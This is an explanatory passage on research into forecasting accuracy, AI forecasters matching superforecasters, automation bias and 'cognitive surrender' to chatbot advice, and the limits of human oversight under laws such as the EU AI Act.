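The researchers also had some people work alone, some work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some argue and share news in online teams. In the first year, seeing the spread improved accuracy, and being in a team improved it more. The teams also had lessons in giving constructive criticism and demanding good evidence, so their advantage may not come from discussion alone.

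The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made the forecast. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question they are twice as large as the Brier scores in the previous section, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
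| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8%, and putting untrained people in teams reduced it by about 18%. Trained teams had 28% less error than untrained individuals. In the first week, however, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones. Some of the "untrained" people had taken the scenario course a year earlier, so the table may understate the effect of training.

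An 8% improvement is modest, but good for a 45-minute course. The course also gave people specific things to look up and do, rather than just telling them to think harder.

### Selection and regression to the mean

After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into five elite teams. These 60 people were the first superforecasters. In the middle weeks that a question was open, they had about a third less error than ordinary trained teams.

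Some of the top forecasters had probably been lucky, so their scores should have regressed toward the mean. If the correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next is 0.5, for example, the top 2% should fall, on average, from about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.2.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, by Mellers and colleagues, reports that superforecasters defied the expected regression to the mean two years in a row. AI Impacts' review of this research, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes some regression but says about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Hardly any would have kept it if the rankings had been pure luck.

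Some people are better at forecasting than others, but it is harder to say how much better the top performers were before the project promoted them. They received a flattering title and skilled teammates at the same time, and either could have raised their scores enough to hide a fall. To find out, the project would have had to leave a random half of its top performers in ordinary teams, but it did not.

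### Traits and habits of good forecasters

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined what correlated with accuracy among 743 of the forecasters. The better ones scored higher on tests of cognitive ability and knew more about politics. The researchers were interested in cognitive reflection, which the bat-and-ball puzzle is meant to test, along with skill with numbers and spotting patterns. Better forecasters also tended towards **actively open-minded thinking**, which means weighing evidence without favouring one's existing beliefs.

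More accurate forecasters spent longer on a question before answering and changed their forecasts more often. Superforecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020 that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while less accurate ones made rare, large changes or confirmed their initial forecasts.

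One question shows why small changes make sense. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes happened in a four-month period, and lowered the figure as time passed. If the risk is the same every day, 20% for four months becomes 11% with two months left and 5% with one month left. Someone who never returns to the question will be badly wrong by December even if nothing has happened. (On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, and the trained teams ended up with a worse score on this question than untrained people working alone.)

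Failing to update also explains many of the worst errors. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

Good forecasters also make fine distinctions between probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) found that rounding the tournament's forecasts to coarser categories made them less accurate. Raising a forecast from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1.

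The experiment randomised only training and teamwork. It did not randomise open-mindedness or frequent updating, so these predict accuracy but may not cause it. A person who returns to a question eight times probably also cares more, reads more news and has more free time. The arithmetic about the South China Sea shows that updating must cause some of the benefit, but ordering uninterested analysts to revise their forecasts every day might just add noise.

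### The BIN model

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) asked how the project's methods had improved forecasts. Their BIN model divides an improvement into the parts due to less bias, more information and less noise.

They explain the three parts with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Without any clues, the right answer is always 25%.

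- **Information:** A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome.
- **Bias:** A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is too high on average.
- **Noise:** A forecaster sees an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss. This person also says 50% or 0%, and the average is right, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome.

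Real forecasters show a mix of bias, information and noise. The researchers took yes-or-no questions from the tournament, coded each one so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and looked at forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. With this coding, bias is a general tendency to expect too much or too little change. Information is the variation in people's forecasts that correlates with what happened, and noise is the rest.

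Finally, they estimated how much each part contributed to the drop in the Brier score. Each estimate depends on the order in which the parts are changed, so they averaged the estimates over all six orders.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

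Each figure is a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score. Noise reduction accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the benefit of training and about half the advantage of superforecasters. In the model, the probability that each method reduced noise was almost 1. The results for bias were much less certain, with a probability of only 0.73 that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams.

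Superforecasters are less noisy partly because of how they were selected. The project chose them for their low error scores over many questions, and a very noisy forecaster couldn't have qualified. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term may also include systematic errors that the model leaves out.

### Whether good forecasting is System 2 correcting System 1

The probability course hardly changed bias, although it aimed to correct mental biases such as neglect of base rates. This is surprising given the familiar view that deliberation catches the mistakes of intuition.

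But the BIN model counts errors as bias only if they push forecasts in one direction on average. Suppose a forecaster ignores base rates, and a vivid story makes one coup seem too likely while a dull one makes another seem too unlikely. These errors cancel out on average, so the model counts them as noise. It also counts overconfidence as noise. The course may therefore have corrected the biases it targeted, and the table doesn't refute the older research on them.

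Satopää and colleagues concluded that for superforecasters "discipline may matter more than creativity", because they succeeded more by avoiding random error than by reading the news unusually well. The researchers suspect that training helped people turn vague phrases such as "very likely" into numbers consistently, and that starting from a base rate steadied their forecasts. Both steps are deliberate, but neither requires people to notice that an intuition is wrong. This suggests that rejecting a tempting first answer is only a small part of forecasting accurately.

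About ten days before a question closed, superforecasters' forecasts of change dropped too low. The researchers suspect that some were shading their forecasts to try to finish first. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% gets a slightly better score if it doesn't happen, which is nearly always the case. Under a proper scoring rule, people get their best average score by reporting what they believe, but those who want to finish first may still gamble on a more extreme forecast.

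### Why averages work and need a push

Averaging several people's forecasts usually beats asking one of them, for the same reason that averaging valuers' estimates did. If three people say 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117. The squared error of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.09, which is 0.027 lower. The difference is the same if the event doesn't happen. It equals the variance of the three forecasts, so averaging helps more when the forecasters disagree more.

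*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, and more complex formulas also reduce bias and draw out more information.

An average of several forecasts can be too close to 50%, however. Suppose that four people start from even odds, each finds an independent piece of evidence, and each concludes that an event is 70% likely. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all four pieces would multiply the odds by 7/3 four times, which gives about 30 to 1, or 97%. If all four people had read the same article instead, 70% would be right.

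The true answer usually lies somewhere in between, so forecasters push the average towards 0 or 1, which they call **extremizing**. One common formula turns an average *p* into

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

With *a* = 1 the forecast stays at 70%, with *a* = 2 it becomes 84%, and with *a* = 4 it becomes 97%. The right value depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, so it has to be estimated from past questions. Forecasts from teammates who share everything they read should need less extremizing than forecasts from strangers. Too much extremizing makes the forecast overconfident.

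Researchers can compare formulas for combining forecasts without randomly assigning people, because they can apply every formula to the same forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's best formula gave more weight to better forecasters and less to old forecasts, then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. Atanasov (2023) cites recent work suggesting that forecasters' skill can improve a crowd's accuracy more than the method of collecting or combining their answers.

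### AI forecasters

Metaculus has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots, since 2024. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead in each season:

| Season | Professionals' lead per question |
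|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The professionals would lead by 20 points if they gave 60% to outcomes to which the bots gave 49%. They would lead by 0.26 points if the bots gave those outcomes 59.8%. A lead of 0.26 points is effectively a tie, because equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

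The comparison is fairly careful. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the ten bots on the team were chosen by their scores on other questions, so a bot couldn't be selected for being lucky on the questions that counted. The professionals had three days for each question and could confer, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points, presumably because many of the bots were poor forecasters and some made the same mistakes.

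In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. While it was under way, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such results were more like exhibition matches than strict tests. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

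De Neufville explains the change by saying that people often use judgement because the full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It needs fewer shortcuts, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on records of past cases.

A separate test, ForecastBench, gave similar results. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters still led the best language model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

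Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's price. According to *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore look as good as a superforecaster by copying the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar objection and says that language models haven't matched superforecasters in the company's own client work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and admits that its sample is small. It also cites large leads for the professionals at Metaculus, a claim that was fair in 2025 but not in 2026.

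Experiments on people who forecast with an AI assistant are mostly out of date. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six questions, and those with a good language model were about a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker one. Even an assistant that the researchers had told to forecast badly helped. But that model was far behind today's, and people who improve on a weak model's forecasts may make a strong model's forecasts worse. Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI for research. If so, some of the "human" scores in contests between people and AI partly measure AI.

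### How far the results reach

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with clear answers that arrive within months. The BIN analysis excluded questions that stayed open longer than 180 days. Within that range, training reduced noise more one to two months before a question closed than in the final month. That is encouraging, but it isn't safe to extrapolate from it to ten years. The experts in Tetlock's earlier work, who forecast up to five years ahead, barely beat chance.

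Good forecasters' habits also work better on some subjects than others. Starting from a base rate requires similar past cases, and updating requires a flow of relevant news. For an unprecedented event, forecasters may have neither until it is too late to be useful. AI is a clear example. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. That summer, top forecasters, both human and AI, had given only a 5% chance of this happening by the end of the year, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

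People who make decisions often need conditional forecasts. A government considering a new tax, for example, wants to know what will happen if it introduces the tax. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. A party might be more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory wouldn't show that its policies were the cause.

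The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can't rerun history to settle such questions. In the game, they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play it forward many times, then compare an AI system's forecast with the decision's effects.

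## How people use advice from a machine

A person who asks an AI system for a diagnosis or a forecast still has to decide whether to accept its answer. They can go wrong by following bad advice or rejecting good advice. Psychologists studied both mistakes, in cockpits and in forecasting, well before chatbots existed.

### Automation bias

**Automation bias** means following a machine's wrong advice (a commission error) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that it weakens human control over AI systems, because people may favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it.

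The classic experiment is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, as if flying a plane, while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker, which happened 100 times. Half of them had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the computer could make mistakes but the gauges and map never did.

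Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives the results:

| | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the computer did not flag | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet they underestimated the computer's reliability, guessing on average that it flagged 81% of events when it actually flagged 94%.

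In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students did better without the computer only on the events where it failed, a limit the abstract leaves out. The computer raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points on ordinary events and lowered it by about 52 points on events where it failed. At those rates, the students would have been better off without it only if it failed on more than about one event in five. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in a real cockpit missing an engine fire is much worse than missing a marker on a map.

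Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one.

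### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described **algorithm aversion**. People who had seen an algorithm make errors tended to avoid it, even if they had also seen it forecast better than a person. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported **algorithm appreciation**. People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

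These findings are compatible, because people in the aversion experiments had watched the algorithm fail. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much seeing such failures matters. In one of its four experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For each student, the chatbot argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure about.

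| The chatbot's first four answers | Switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

"Feedback" here means that the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. Students who got it learned to distrust a bad adviser. Without it, being wrong four times in a row didn't make the chatbot any less persuasive. (The difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.)

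Another of the experiments compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave every participant feedback. GPT-5 persuaded people on the last question 90% of the time if all its earlier advice had been right, but only 55% of the time if half of it had been wrong. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%. Visible errors therefore reduced the AI's persuasiveness much more than the humans', as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, but even then the AI was no less persuasive than the humans. The comparison isn't quite fair, since GPT-5's messages were about four times as long and the human advisers often didn't know the subject.

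People seem to trust a machine at first and lose that trust when they see it fail. Aversion to its advice should therefore be more common where errors show up quickly, and over-reliance where feedback comes late or never.

People resist advice more when they are sure of their own answer. In Logg and colleagues' study, professionals who made forecasts regularly gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and this made them less accurate. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites evidence that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks.

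### Shaw and Nave's experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people reason when they can consult a chatbot. They looked for **cognitive surrender**, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of the work to a tool but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator.

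Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample. Everyone answered seven questions like those on Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. People with AI access had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each question and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject.

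In Study 1, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, about a third of them without a chatbot. The others opened the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

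In Study 2, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each question. In Study 3, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. In both studies, everyone had the chatbot on all but one question, which served as the comparison.

| Percentage of answers correct | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
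| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Study 2, no time limit* | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds* | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

*The AI columns for Study 2 cover only people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

The time limit made people less accurate with or without the chatbot. But people who got correct answers from the chatbot did much better under the time limit than people who had unlimited time and no chatbot. People followed the chatbot's wrong advice about three-quarters of the time, whether or not they had a time limit.

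Shaw and Nave found that incentives and feedback raised the share of the AI's wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also became slightly more likely to accept right answers, so they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even so, wrong advice left them about 19 points less accurate than they were without AI. Shaw and Nave always combined the incentives with the feedback, so their results don't show which one helped.

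People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, and those who enjoy effortful thinking, were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

### How much of this is surrender

The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people. The chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people answered wrongly more than half the time without it, so many who followed its bad advice would have made a mistake anyway.

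The fall in accuracy measures the chatbot's effect better than the follow rate does. In Study 1, accuracy fell by 14.3 points on questions where the chatbot's advice was wrong, and people opened the chatbot on 52.8% of those questions. If it had no effect when left closed, it lowered accuracy by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points, when opened. So for every 80 people who followed a wrong answer, about 27 would otherwise have been right. The effect is still large, but about a third of what the follow rate suggests.

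Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone failed to think about it. Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender, but some of these people may have read the explanation, checked it and believed it. Participants in Meyer and Frederick's studies similarly kept the answer of 10 cents after seeing arithmetic that contradicted it.

### From advice to acceptance

The earlier research on intuition suggests how people come to accept a machine's mistake. They see the machine's answer before they have worked out their own, so it acts as an anchor. The answer also feels right because it is fluently written. This keeps their uncertainty below De Neys's deliberation threshold, so they don't check it.

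The role of anchoring in how people use a machine's advice is mostly an inference from other research. To test it, researchers would need to give some people the advice before they answer and others the same advice afterwards. Jones and colleagues' participants had all committed to an answer before they got any advice, and many still changed it. Advice can therefore persuade people even when it doesn't come first, though it may be more persuasive when it does.

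There is much better evidence that AI advice makes people less willing to admit doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, access to the system's advice almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. In the first experiment, the share of these responses fell from 36% to 6%.

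In the second, larger stage, 812 people also rated their confidence. Among those with no money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 and accuracy was 28% without AI, compared with 76 and 10% with it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, and "I don't know" responses still fell from 35% to 1%.

These results show that having an answer available reduces doubt. The researchers didn't compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same advice, so it's unclear whether fluent wording is the reason.

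It is harder to establish whether low doubt then stops people from checking, since Shaw and Nave inferred a lack of checking from people's answers. Their third study gives some support, because incentives and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice. Some people must therefore have been able to catch the errors but hadn't tried hard enough. But people still accepted most of the wrong advice, so lack of effort probably isn't the whole explanation. Money alone had a modest effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for advice a little less often, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%.

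### When following the machine makes sense

Relying on a tool that is usually right can be sensible, even if it is sometimes wrong. Shaw agrees. He told PsyPost that cognitive surrender isn't the same as using AI irrationally, and that the main issue is whether people know when AI is doing their thinking for them (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*).

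In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, right advice from a chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. Since right and wrong advice were about equally common, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the questions right overall, compared with 46% for people without it. If people had kept using it in the same way, it would have had to be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time before they were better off without it.

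Ordinary chatbots are much more accurate than that on these puzzles. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites 2023 results in which ChatGPT-4 answered 96% of them correctly, compared with 38% for people.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 960 of them right, and people reject its advice at the rates in Study 1, 7.3% for right answers and 20.2% for wrong ones. Their rejections would introduce about 70 errors and correct at most about 8, so they would do better to accept every answer. This is Meehl's problem of too many broken legs again, and it gets worse as the machine improves.

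People's confidence is harder to defend, because in Study 1 it rose by 11.7 points while overall accuracy rose by only about 5. People with the chatbot were therefore more overconfident than people without it. A person who feels equally sure of the machine's good and bad answers can't tell which ones to check. The students in Skitka's experiment had even less excuse for following wrong instructions, because they knew the gauges were always right and could have looked at them.

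The experiment with the rigged chatbot therefore shows how people respond to errors, but not how often they will meet them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current system would rarely get these puzzles wrong. People might more often reject a mistake that surprised them, since these wrong answers matched what many of them already thought. But a better system is likely to make its errors on harder questions, where people have less knowledge to check the answers with. The film questions provide slight evidence of this. Several 2026 models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried on them were often right, but all failed on the hardest question.

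Jones and colleagues' work is the closest thing to a replication with newer models. It supports the finding that people accept wrong answers from an AI, but it used different questions and told the models to be as persuasive as possible. An assistant that gives a wrong answer by mistake may argue for it less persuasively.

### System 3 and System 0

Shaw and Nave think their results justify adding a third system of thought. They define **System 3** as artificial cognition outside the brain and describe it as automated, data-driven and responsive to its user. In their theory, it can assist or replace intuition and deliberation.

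A group that includes Massimo Chiriatti, who proposed a rival idea called **System 0** in 2021, disagrees. In *Before You Think* (2026), Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues make three objections to System 3:

- Cognitive surrender is just deference, as when a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning.
- The theory assumes that people decide to consult an AI, but AI increasingly shapes what they see without being asked.
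- People can only surrender to something outside themselves, so an AI they surrender to can't be a system of their own mind.

The first objection is the strongest. The group predicts that a confident human adviser would produce much the same results as the chatbot. Jones and colleagues' comparison partly supports this. Human advisers were also persuasive, with an overall success rate of 65% against 83% for GPT-5. That looks like a difference of degree, and the AI's longer messages may explain some of it.

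Shaw and Nave argued that feedback would help distinguish surrender from a rule of thumb such as "the AI is usually right", because evidence of errors should weaken the rule. Feedback did reduce people's deference considerably, which is consistent with a rule of thumb. The deference that remained could also have come from such a rule, because the chatbot was still right half the time.

"System 3" is also a different kind of thing from the other two systems, which Evans and Stanovich define by whether a person's thinking needs working memory. A chatbot is a source of information, and the person still uses intuition or deliberation to decide whether to consult it and believe it. The name draws attention to an important change in how people work, but the interpretation of the experiments doesn't depend on it.

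System 0 is the idea that AI acts as a layer beneath intuition and deliberation, selecting and arranging information before a person starts to think. For example, an AI summary at the top of a search page filters information for relevance before the user reads it. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues worry about "cognitive colonization", in which a company's aims, such as keeping users engaged, become part of how people think without their noticing.

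This idea is closer to everyday AI use than a puzzle with a chatbot beside it, but it is harder to test. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) is sympathetic to it but calls it a theoretical proposal that has not yet been directly validated. Defenders of the idea point to a 2023 study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, in which people worked on a simulated medical task with a biased AI and kept making its errors after they lost access to it. The result is worrying, but explaining it doesn't require a new system of thought, because people who see many wrong diagnoses may learn the wrong rule, as they can from a bad teacher.

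### Why explanations often don't help

People followed most of the wrong answers from Shaw and Nave's chatbot, even though it gave a short explanation with every answer. Asking an AI system to explain its answers may therefore not be enough to help people spot the bad ones.

Jones and colleagues compared having a conversation with an AI to seeing a hint that only named an answer. When students were confident in a correct answer and the AI gave a wrong one, 17% switched after a hint and 42% after a conversation. The conversations differed from the hints in more than their arguments, but this result would be surprising if arguments mainly exposed mistakes.

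Explanations help people spot wrong answers only if wrong answers come with noticeably worse explanations, but language models can write a plausible case for almost anything. In the experiment with human advisers, people accepted 65% of the humans' arguments for true answers and 33% of their arguments for false ones. They accepted 78% and 63% of GPT-5's arguments, respectively, though the study was too small to be sure that the gap was narrower for GPT-5.

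People may also read an AI's explanation uncritically. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research showing that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. If the AI makes the same mistake they did, they have little reason to examine its argument.

Explanations should help when they make checking an answer easier than working it out. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, a reader who is told that the ball costs 5 cents can confirm it in seconds without algebra. But if a chatbot explains that a team's uniform in a film was red because red suits the story, the reader still has to watch the film to check.

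Some of Jones and colleagues' results fit this account. In early conversations without feedback, on questions where students felt confident, the chatbot persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When given only hints, they accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The arguments seem to have let students check the advice against what they knew. In two other experiments, on questions where people were unsure, the chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. These comparisons of early conversations were exploratory, and in the experiment with confident students, the advantage for right answers was not detectable in the first conversation.

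Pointing people to evidence may be more useful than giving them a fluent argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on it less. These are correlations, so people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

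## Whether human review corrects AI errors

Companies and governments that use AI for important decisions often have a person check its answers. In the experiments on advice, people accepted most of the wrong answers they saw and rejected a few of the right ones, which is reason to doubt this safeguard. But a reviewer who misses most errors could still be worth having if the AI makes enough of them.

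### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
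- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- halt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that human overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it mentions by name. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

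None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that late technical standards made compliance harder than expected. It also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

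On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to make a broader commitment that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails, the first of which is that AI does what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which is very different from a clerk checking loan decisions, but in both cases the safeguard works only if people can tell when the AI is wrong.

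Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much, because the bias can persist even after training and explicit instructions to verify a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on developers, because the bias depends partly on where and how people use a system. For example, a developer can warn a bank about over-reliance but doesn't decide how many applications each clerk must review in an hour.

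### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as European data protection law does. Others require that a person have discretion over the final decision. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which the reviewer can override the algorithm, understands it and doesn't rely on it too much.

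Green argued that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. People with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

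Green also argues that these policies can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that faces complaints about an unreliable algorithm can reply that a human reviewer has the final say. If the algorithm then harms someone, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the officials who chose the system.

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green pointed out that a score is useless if it only confirms what a judge would have done anyway. To improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, which is what worried the court.

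*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives examples of misplaced blame. After two Boeing 737 Max planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. Boeing had misled the regulator about that system, so the pilots' training materials did not explain it properly.

Green's proposal would still allow human review, but an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned form of review works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had examined and approved this justification.

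Green mentioned one study that goes against his view. Staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, probably because they had information that the algorithm lacked, such as what the caller had said about the child.

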